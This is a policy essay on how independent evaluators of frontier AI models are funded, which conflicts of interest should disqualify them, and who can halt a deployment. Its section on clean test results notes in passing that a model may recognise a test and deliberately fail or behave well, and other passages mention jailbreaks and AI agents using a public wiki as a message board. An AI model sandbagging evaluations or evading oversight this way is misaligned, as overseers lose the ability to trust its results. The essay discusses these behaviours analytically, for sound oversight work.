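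The fall in pollution is less likely to carry over to AI than the improvement in reporting, because a government regulator received Gujarat's audit reports and could fine or close a plant. The regulator also helped make the reform last. 3ie, which helped fund the research, says in its brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the regulator was on the study team and approved the changes being tested. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator changed its audit rules in 2015 to require random assignment. The United States has no federal regulator with comparable powers over frontier models, so a pool there would have to start without one.

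### The warning from credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top grades to many mortgage investments that later collapsed. The fees may explain only part of this failure, because the agencies could also have honestly underestimated how many homeowners would default at once.

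Theoretical work gives a clearer reason to worry about who chooses the rating agency. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Bolton and others, which found that more competition between agencies worsens the information they provide. A borrower that can choose among several agencies can hire the most generous one, which gives the stricter ones a reason to relax their standards. Duflo and her co-authors conclude that, other things being equal, society may benefit from rules that restrict this shopping around.

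Both the theoretical model and the experiment support the worry that developers would pick lenient verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, though the model is weaker evidence. If a regulator or an independent fund chose instead, verifiers would have to compete for its approval, and a reputation for finding problems could win them work.

### Who pays now

Much of the money for outside evaluation comes from donors. On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, which it planned to spend on work such as risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents, and tracking whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves. Its donors include foundations, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and funds that pool many people's gifts.

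METR's *Why donate?* says this wide range of donors helps keep its evaluations independent. But the donor list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how much METR depends on its largest donor. METR has also tightened its rules on donations from AI company employees. In an earlier appeal, Barnes said it would accept them from anyone except senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any gift made or directed by frontier company employees.

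Other groups rely heavily on a single funder. Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks, received a $22.7 million grant from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving in October 2026, up from $8.5 million in April 2025, according to its list *Funders*. Such grants let a group expand quickly, but it could have to shrink just as quickly if the foundation changed its mind.

Governments pay for their own institutes and also support private evaluators. The AI Security Institute is one of METR's donors, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon give it free tokens. A company could withdraw these without breaking an evaluation contract.

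METR also competes with frontier AI developers for staff. Barnes wrote that the developers' "skyrocketing" pay meant fundraising limited how many people METR could hire. A fixed source of funding will therefore pay for fewer experts each year as the industry grows.

### Anthropic and Accenture

The largest announced plan relies on a developer's money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how Accenture, a consulting firm, will place evaluators inside Anthropic. They will assess its models' alignment, test safeguards and attack the models to find weaknesses. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work.

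Anthropic and Accenture each "expect to invest at least $1 billion" in evaluation capacity over five years. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* (2026) describes both as "committing" the money, which is stronger than Anthropic's wording. If Anthropic spends what it expects, it will average at least $200 million a year, far more than a typical evaluator can raise from donors.

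Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will pay directly for now, but says the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't yet exist. That is a reasonable argument for a temporary arrangement. But a five-year plan could make replacing it with a better one less urgent, especially if other developers sign similar deals and evaluators come to depend on them.

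Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In an earlier deal, the two companies announced a business group built around Claude and training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A damning report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales, even if Anthropic never complained.

As a large user of Claude, Accenture has reasons to want to know about Claude's faults, and its experience with business customers may help it find them, but it has less reason to want its clients to read about them. Under the ISO/IEC standard on product testing, an evaluator with a user interest in the product isn't a third party. The arrangement also conflicts with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer.

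### Comparing the options

A funding system should make it hard for a developer to punish an evaluator for unfavorable findings, keep the developer from choosing a lenient evaluator, and provide more money as the amount of evaluation work grows. The main options differ on each point.

| Who pays | Who can cut the money | Who picks the evaluator | Can it grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer | Quickly, if the developer wants it to |
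| A pooled industry fund | Member companies, if joining is voluntary | The fund | Yes, if contributions rise with AI spending |
| A regulator's levy | The legislature or the regulator | The regulator or a body it appoints | Yes, if the law ties the levy to AI spending |
| Insurers | The insurer, or a developer that drops its cover | Usually the insurer | Only if developers need insurance |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors choose whom to fund; developers choose whom to admit | Sometimes quickly, but unpredictably |
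| Taxation | The government of the day | The government | Yes, but it competes with other public spending |

Koivula and Tlaie make the most detailed case for a pooled fund. Companies would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, move them to a different company after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. At the spending levels they used, each leading company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. Anthropic's plan with Accenture suggests that this could be too little, since it is expected to average $200 million a year, four times the top of that range.

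A company that disliked a report could also threaten to leave the fund, and the fund's managers might pick more lenient evaluators to keep the company. Requiring members to keep paying for several years after giving notice would make such threats less effective. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding, but the forum belongs to the developers.

A compulsory levy would remove that threat. The researchers in Gujarat proposed that, after the experiment, the regulator charge every plant that needed an audit and treat failure to pay as an offence in itself. The regulator already charged plants for its own pollution tests, so the change was modest. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a milder version for the United States, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors,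 collect fees from industry and assign auditors to audits. The neutral assignment follows the same principle as Gujarat's reform, but companies would opt in to the fees, so a developer with something to hide could stay out.

Funding evaluators through taxation makes them least dependent on developers' money, and it can pay for work that no company would commission, such as tests of a rival government's models. But it also exposes evaluators to politics. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of American agencies and will increase partisan influence over them. A government that wants its national AI companies to win may be as reluctant to hear bad news as the companies are. A levy carries some of the same risk, but a dedicated income set in law is harder to cut quietly than an annual budget.

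Insurance has a promising history. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person. More than 20 businesspeople then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the TÜV organisations that now test cars and medical devices. An insurer that must pay for accidents wants an accurate inspection, and it can charge a careless company more. But Koivula and Tlaie point out that AI risks may be global, unlike a boiler explosion, and that the incentive won't work without strong liability laws. An insurer also can't lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one a hundred times worse.

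Philanthropy is most useful when nobody has asked for the evaluation. A donor can pay for a new test method or for a study that developers would prefer not to see. But Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropic funding too unpredictable and too small to support evaluation across the industry.

A compulsory levy, with evaluators chosen by a body that neither the developers nor the current government controls, does best on the three points. It would require legislation, so for now a pooled fund that picks the evaluators is the better choice. Under either arrangement, donors should keep paying for independent research, because a single body choosing evaluators could have blind spots, and donor funding would let the evaluators it passed over keep working. A developer that pays an evaluator directly should at least let someone else choose the evaluator, which would cost the developer nothing extra.

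A fund could also pay the commercial price for tokens, so that evaluators no longer rely on free ones. But an unreleased model has no commercial price, so evaluators would still need a law or a long-term contract to guarantee them access to it.

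## Which conflicts of interest should disqualify an evaluator?

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when a tie gives them a reason to prefer one finding over another, whether or not they act on it. Someone paid by a neutral fund would still have a conflict if their savings were in the developer's shares. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a test for serious conflicts from METR's conflict policy. Staff write down the full details of a conflict and ask whether publishing them would make a reasonable outsider trust the assessment materially less.

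A conflict can belong to one person, such as shares, a former job or a friendship, or to the whole organisation, such as a second contract with the developer. There are four main remedies. Disclosure means telling readers about the tie. Recusal takes the conflicted person off the work. Divestment ends the tie, for instance by selling the shares or dropping the contract. Exclusion bars the person or organisation from evaluating that developer, for a fixed period or permanently.

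| Conflict | Disclosure | Recusal | Divestment | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | | | | |
| Shares in the developer | Too weak alone | Works | Works best | Until the shares are sold |
| Recent job at the developer | Useful | Works, at a cost in knowledge | Impossible | For a fixed period after leaving |
| Talks about a future job | Too weak alone | Works from the first conversation | End the talks | Until the talks end |
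| Marriage or close friendship | Useful but intrusive | Works | Impossible | Rarely needed |
| **Organisational** | | | | |
| Other business with the developer | Too weak if the business is large | Helps little | Drop the business | If it keeps the business |
| Donors with a stake in the developer | Useful, with amounts | Helps little | Find other donors | Would remove much of the field |
| Dependence on one client | Useful | Helps little | Find other clients | After several years over a limit |

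Recusal helps little with an organisation's conflicts because any colleague who takes over draws a salary from the same budget.

### What disclosure does to advice

Disclosing a conflict of interest is the easiest remedy, but it sometimes backfires. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar after a quick look from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely suggested a figure to each person. The estimators and some of the advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, while the other advisers earned more when the estimates were high.

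Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with an undisclosed incentive to push the figure up suggested about $20, and those whose incentive was disclosed to the estimators suggested about $24. Estimators discounted the advice after a disclosure, but not by enough, and they earned less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict. Advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. They may also have felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

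*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow the advice because refusing it would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to have a conflict. Those who would have to disclose it turned it down more often and gave better advice.

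These were brief encounters between strangers over small sums, whereas an evaluator has a reputation to protect. Most people also read an evaluation in private, so they would feel little pressure to accept it. But readers would find it at least as hard as the coin estimators did to judge how far to discount it. If a report on a model's safeguards discloses that its lead author owns $500,000 of the developer's shares, a reader can't tell which sentences to distrust. Disclosure rules probably do the most good before the work starts, when an evaluator who dreads disclosing a stake can still sell the shares or decline the job. METR's test makes use of this by having staff imagine the disclosure first.

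### Shares, jobs and marriages

Evaluators and developers already agree that people should not evaluate a company they hold shares in. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess, and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) requires staff not to take part in evaluating a company in which they have a financial interest.

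It is harder to decide which jobs should disqualify an evaluator. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, evaluators should disclose potential conflicts, and its checklist includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this question misses people who have just left the developer, just finished consulting for it, or hope to join it. Medical and scientific journals usually cover a longer period. PNAS, for example, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before submission.

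The gap has affected real reports. According to Bak-Coleman, one person credited in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, had recently left OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't show this. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". That answer was accurate, and METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in the report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. But readers who saw the disclosure, like the coin estimators, still had to judge how much to discount for the conflict.

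Negotiating a job with a company should be treated more strictly than having worked there. A former employee may feel loyalty or resentment towards the company, but someone hoping for an offer has a financial interest in pleasing it now. In medicine, the chair of the committee that monitored VIGOR, Merck's trial of the painkiller Vioxx, agreed to consult for Merck as the trial was ending. An evaluator should step aside when job talks begin, and one who accepts a job should have to wait before starting it. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between evaluators and AI companies.

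A long cooling-off period would exclude some of the field's best-informed people, but it could apply only to some tasks. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let experts with a relevant tie discuss a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations their tie affects. A recent employee could likewise explain to evaluators how a developer's monitoring works and leave the verdict to others. Current employees should not judge their own company on the public's behalf, even with a limited role, given the pressure that Boeing's representatives reported.

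Divestment cannot resolve a conflict of interest that arises from a marriage. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. If so, the board seat created no conflict during the investigation, unless Christiano and the foundation were already discussing it. It would still create a conflict in the investigator's future work on OpenAI, for which recusal would be the natural remedy.

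### Index funds and a listed Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so evaluators may own a little of the company through pension and index funds without choosing to. If an evaluator has $100,000 in a fund and Anthropic makes up 2% of it, their stake is $2,000, and a report that knocked 20% off Anthropic's share price would cost them $400. That is too little to matter, and excluding everyone with such a fund would rule out most people who have a pension. American ethics rules for federal officials likewise exempt holdings inside diversified funds. A fund that invests only in AI companies is different, because a few developers could make up much of its value.

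The listing makes divestment easier, since former employees can now sell their shares on the open market once any restrictions expire. It also creates a new temptation for embedded evaluators, who may learn of a serious fault weeks before the public does and could profit by selling shares or betting that the price will fall. Trading on such information is generally illegal, but an evaluation organisation can go further and bar its staff from trading in any individual AI company. The ban would also cover bets against a developer, because such bets would give an evaluator a reason to be too harsh.

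### What Enron paid Arthur Andersen

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. An auditor who challenged Enron's accounts put both fees at risk. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed at the end of 2001. When Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off its Enron work.

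In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling certain services to the listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems, and requires the client's audit committee to approve others. The ban is meant to stop a firm from going easy on a client that buys a lot from it, and from checking its own work, as when it designs a financial system and then audits the figures the system produces.

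Enron was an extreme case, and other evidence is less clear. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between the fees auditors earned for other services and their willingness to warn that a client might fail. They suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the fees. AI evaluators have less to fear, because few have been sued and there are no agreed standards for showing that one was careless.

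For AI, limits on an evaluator's other business should cover reselling a developer's models, as Accenture does with Claude, and helping to design a safeguard and then testing it. Apollo Research takes market-rate fees for evaluations but refuses separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Money from a developer's competitor can also bias a finding. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but that it does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. It is unclear from public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

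### Fee limits in a field with few clients

Auditors also face limits on how much of their income may come from one client. Under the international code of ethics for accountants, an auditor that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed client for two years running must tell the client's board and have an outside accountant review its work. If the fees stay above 15% for five years, it must normally resign. Under Britain's stricter standard, a firm should not audit a listed company whose fees will regularly exceed 10% of the firm's income, or an unlisted company whose fees will regularly exceed 15%.

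An AI evaluator would struggle to meet either limit. A firm whose only income is evaluation fees needs at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each at or below 15% of its income, and at least ten to keep each at or below 10%. If it evaluated all six companies that signed the White House accord for equal fees, it would get almost 17% of its income from each.

Firms could take on other customers, such as banks that want to test a model before buying it. A pooled fund would also help. Until one exists, a regulator could allow a higher limit for a few years and require an outside review of any evaluator that exceeds 15%. The calculation should include free tokens at their market price.

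Fee limits can also miss conflicts of interest. Enron's $52 million in fees was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so Andersen as a firm would have passed easily. The pressure fell on its Houston office, where Enron was an enormous client. Accenture would also pass, even if it received all of the roughly $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to spend on evaluation, because that is well under 1% of its revenue. The limit should therefore also apply to the team or office that does the evaluation. A firm that passes may still have too much other business with the developer.

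### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch's contract with OpenAI had prevented it from revealing the partnership earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

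Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about OpenAI's involvement. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. No evidence emerged that OpenAI had broken this promise, but outsiders couldn't check whether it had. The contributors had a separate complaint, because any who did not want to work for OpenAI had lost the chance to refuse.

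Epoch then disclosed what OpenAI owned and could see, and set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A much higher score on the other problems than on these would suggest that a model had learned from the answers. In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI's figure could still have been accurate, since OpenAI may have used a stronger version of the model, more computing power and a different selection of problems. But readers now had a result from someone other than the company selling the model. The reserved problems gave readers more reason to trust the results than a funding disclosure could, because they made cheating detectable.

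### Are evaluators too close to effective altruism?

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most urgent dangers, and its donors paid for much of the early work on AI evaluation. Critics say this makes evaluators too close to one another, to the developers, and to a cause.

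Bak-Coleman describes a circle in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that inspected those companies. SE Gyges traces one such path from Anthropic's investors to the evaluator METR. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, the largest charity in the field, are investors in Anthropic. The charity's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a program that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff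 have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants.

The charge also has a political version. *The AI Eval Political Economy* points out that the same donors fund evaluators and the groups that lobby for laws requiring evaluations, so the lobbyists in effect seek work for their sister organisations. It cites Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft a California AI safety bill while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells AI evaluations. Hendrycks later gave up his stake in the company, but by then the conflict had reduced support for the bill.

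Evaluators and their defenders have several replies. METR accepts no money from AI companies, and its donors include foundations with no special focus on AI, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former developer staff are well suited to judging models. Those donors paid for this work when hardly anyone else would. Believing that a technology is dangerous is a common reason for wanting to test it, and few people would bar a doctor who opposes smoking from studying lung cancer.

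METR has repeatedly judged the current risk of catastrophe to be low, which is some evidence against the claim that its donors' fears drive its conclusions. But these findings don't answer the charge that METR is too friendly with Anthropic, because a critic who believed that would expect the same findings.

A person's beliefs should be handled differently from their shareholdings. The American Medical Informatics Association recognises "conflicts of conscience", which arise from relationships or from social, moral or political views, and manages them much as it does financial conflicts. The FDA prefers trial committee members without strong views. Applied to AI, that preference would exclude people who are sure the models are safe as well as people who fear them, and it might leave almost nobody who understands the subject. It would be better to use several evaluators with different donors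 and expectations, and to have each publish how much its large donors give.

Gyges also proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. This would be cheap and would fix a weakness in METR's own test, which leaves METR to decide what a reasonable outsider would think.

### A former employee with unsold shares

Suppose an engineer left a publicly traded AI developer nine months ago and now works for a nonprofit evaluator. The engineer built part of the system that monitors the developer's AI agents, and still owns $2 million of the developer's shares. The nonprofit wants the engineer to lead an evaluation of that monitoring system. If a critical report cut the share price by 10%, the engineer would lose $200,000.

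An engineer who owns shares in the developer should sell them before leading its evaluation, which would remove the financial conflict. Disclosing the shares would leave readers guessing how much the risk of losing money had affected the verdict. Putting them in a trust run by someone else wouldn't help as long as the engineer knew they were still there. If the developer had only recently gone public, a lock-up agreement might forbid the sale for several months, and the engineer should not lead the evaluation during that time.

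Even after a sale, the engineer would be judging their own work and that of former colleagues, so somebody else should lead this evaluation. The engineer could still give the team a written account of how the system works and where it might fail. The team should check that account against the developer's records and disclose the engineer's role in its report. After a cooling-off period of perhaps two years, the engineer could lead evaluations of systems they did not build.

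The nonprofit could reasonably put the engineer in charge of evaluating a rival developer only after the shares were gone, because a harsh report on the rival could raise the shares' value.

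## Who should be able to halt a deployment?

Even if an evaluator with no conflicts of interest finds that a model is too dangerous to release, the developer may release it anyway. Under most current arrangements, the evaluator can only advise. Stronger arrangements range from requiring the developer's board to respond to the advice to letting a government order the model off the market. A halt can also be partial, such as delaying a launch by a week, switching off one ability or serving only vetted customers.

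The table lists the options from weakest to strongest. The last column covers a halt that turns out to be a mistake.

| Power | Who decides | How fast | On what evidence | How the developer appeals | Who pays for a mistaken halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | The developer's managers | Hours or days | Whatever the evaluator saw | It can ignore the advice | The developer |
| Published advice | The developer's managers, under public pressure | Days or weeks, after a check for secrets | What the evaluator may publish | It publishes a reply | The developer, though the evaluator loses credibility |
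| Duty to comply or explain | The developer's board | By a fixed deadline | The evaluator's full report | It explains its refusal | The developer |
| Threshold the developer sets for itself | The developer, under its own rule | As soon as the result is in | A test named in advance | It retests, under rules also set in advance | The developer |
| Contractual veto | The evaluator | At once | A standard in the contract | To an arbitrator | Whoever the contract names |
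| Regulator's stop order | The regulator | Hours in an emergency, otherwise months | A standard in law | To the regulator, then the courts | Usually the developer and its customers |

Whoever decides whether to halt a deployment rarely bears the losses from both kinds of mistake. An evaluator loses little if it stops a safe model, and a developer that releases a dangerous one may not be able to pay for the damage.

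### What companies do with advice

Private advice works well when a flaw is easy to fix. The evaluator can report it immediately, and the developer can fix it without embarrassment. But if the remedy is to postpone a valuable launch, the developer can decline and nobody outside will know.

Publication is supposed to make advice harder to ignore. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for signs that it does. They collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

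Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted if the company described a particular remedy, such as a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The researchers documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

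The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, because a developer that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Companies have good reasons not to describe security fixes in detail. The study also leaves out advice that evaluators gave only in private. But people outside the company can't tell a quiet fix from no fix, so they can't rely on publicity to get flaws fixed. *Audit Cards* similarly argues that audits can do their job only if they are rigorous and feed into decisions.

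A duty to comply or explain would close much of this gap with little added burden. British listed companies already follow their corporate governance code on these terms. An AI evaluator would send a serious finding and a recommendation to the developer's board, which would have perhaps ten days to accept the recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing. The deadline would have to come before the release. The board committee called for in the White House accord could take on this duty.

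A board can still give a poor explanation and go ahead, but the duty to explain at least creates a record that named people read the warning before the launch.

### What a clean test shows

Evaluators' advice carries more weight if the developer has already said what would make it halt a deployment. Saying this in advance matters most for tests in which nothing bad happens, because their results are easy to overrate.

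Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended computer, on 5% of attempts. Each attempt fails 95% of the time, so the chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 8%. Roughly one evaluator in 13 would see a spotless result from this model. Rarer successes are much easier to miss:

| True success rate | Chance that 50 attempts all fail | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing a success |
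|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 29,956 |

A criminal who made 50 attempts with the model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and could make more than 50. The table's estimates are also optimistic, because they assume that the attempts are independent and that the model performs as well as it can. A model that recognises the test and fails on purpose could fail all 29,956 times.

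After a clean run, the developer can reasonably say that the model passed and the evaluator can reasonably say that it needs more attempts, but each has an interest in its own answer. The developer may also be tempted to repeat a test that went badly. If it could run the 50-attempt test three times and report only the best result, the 5% model would appear clean 21% of the time.

Fixing the threshold beforehand prevents this, much as stopping boundaries do in clinical trials. The rule should name the task, the tools the model gets, the number of attempts and the number of successes that will delay the release. For example, the two sides could agree on 300 attempts and a delay after any success. That rule would catch a model with a 1% success rate about 95% of the time. It would also delay about 26% of models with a 0.1% success rate, even though both sides might have been willing to accept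 that rate. Running more attempts and allowing more successes before a delay would separate the two kinds of model better, but would cost more. The developer and evaluator should settle this trade-off before either knows which kind of error would benefit it.

The rule should also set how long a pass lasts. Developers often test for a weaker ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, which should leave time to add safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart warn that this can fail because the two abilities may appear together, or so close together that the model acquires the dangerous one before the next test. They conclude that evaluations can mark the latest point at which somebody must act. A pass should therefore expire after a set amount of further training, or when someone finds a better way to draw out the model's abilities.

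A developer that promises to halt deployment at a threshold it sets itself can also change that threshold the week before a launch. The promise is more credible if an outsider runs the test and changes to the threshold take effect only after public notice. The wording of the threshold also matters, since METR and Anthropic read Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research differently.

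### Who has to prove what

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction object to this whole approach. Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how to prevent one, so these critics think a company should have to show that its work is safe before it continues. An evaluation regime instead lets the company continue until an outsider demonstrates a danger. The outsider has less money and time than the company, and often needs the company's permission to investigate. If the outsider finds nothing, the public may take that as reassurance.

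Fifty failed attempts are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, which supports the critics. Good behaviour in a test is even weaker evidence about a model's intentions, since the model may behave well only because it recognises the test.

Defenders of evaluation reply that most countries allow a new product until lawmakers restrict it, and that test results help persuade lawmakers to act. Evaluators also build up methods and staff that a future law could use. American drug law, for example, shifted the burden of proof to drug makers in stages. After a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress required makers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, it required them to show that drugs worked. But both reforms followed deaths, which is what the critics want to avoid, and one case of binding action out of 211 findings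 so far gives little support to the hope that evidence will move governments.

A second reply is that nobody knows how to prove an advanced model safe, so a strict burden of proof would amount to a ban, which some of the critics would welcome. Developers already complain of impossible standards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that probably no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks (ways of getting around its safeguards). It argued that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

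The burden of proof could shift to the developer when a model crosses an agreed threshold. Below the threshold, anyone who wanted a halt would have to give evidence of danger. Above it, the developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient, and would have to delay release if the tests were inconclusive. This only partly answers the critics, because it still relies on tests to show when a model has crossed the threshold. But it would stop a developer from treating an evaluator's uncertainty as permission to release a model that both sides consider dangerous without safeguards.

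### Would a veto compromise the evaluator?

A developer could agree by contract not to release a model without the evaluator's consent. That would give the evaluator real power without waiting for a new law, but it would also change the evaluator's position.

If an evaluator can block a release but doesn't, it has in effect approved the release. If the model later causes harm, the evaluator's judgement is in question, which gives it a reason to play down the evidence. The FAA faced this conflict after the first 737 MAX crash, when it reviewed an aircraft it had approved. The car industry's strictest grade of independence also keeps the assessor separate from release authority, and a veto would give the evaluator part of that authority.

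A veto would also put pressure on the evaluator. A developer with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in about $96 million a week, and a claim for one week of lost sales could bankrupt a nonprofit evaluator. Fear of such claims might make the evaluator too lenient. It might instead become too strict, since people would blame it for harm from a model it allowed but seldom for the lost benefits of a model it blocked.

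On the other hand, an evaluator already shares some responsibility, because the public tends to take its silence as approval. Someone has to make the final decision, and the developer has a much larger stake in the outcome than the evaluator does. Sharing the blame might also make an evaluator more careful.

A temporary hold would keep most of the benefit of letting an evaluator halt a deployment. If a model crossed the agreed threshold, the evaluator could delay its release for perhaps ten days, and the board or a regulator would then have to decide whether to release it. The evaluator would only have to report the test result, which is its job. An arbitrator could lift a hold that didn't meet the contract's terms. The contract should also protect the evaluator from damages if it acted in good faith, so the developer would bear the cost of a mistaken delay. The weakness, as with every contract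 in this field, is that a developer that dislikes being delayed can choose a different evaluator next time.

### What the EU can order

A regulator's power to halt a deployment doesn't depend on the developer's consent. The European Commission gained this power over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and exercises it through its AI Office. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the power applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

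Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the European Commission's powers under the AI Act article by article. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or have others test it, and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Before issuing an order, it normally holds a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also impose them for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model. A developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but it can get damages for a mistaken order only if it proves a serious breach of the law.

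On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told a journalist that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The journalist had asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, which had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Commission has so far relied on milder tools. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and Cornelißen puts the number of recipients at more than 30. By early December the Commission had announced no order to restrict or withdraw a model.

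The EU's AI evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers to enforce the AI Act took effect (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit that small can't watch every developer closely, so it depends on companies to report incidents promptly and on outside evaluators to test models.

### The order against Anthropic

The US Commerce Department has already used a law written for exports to force two frontier models off the market. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing.

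On Friday 12 June, at 5:21pm, Anthropic received a letter that required a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own employees, could use either model. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

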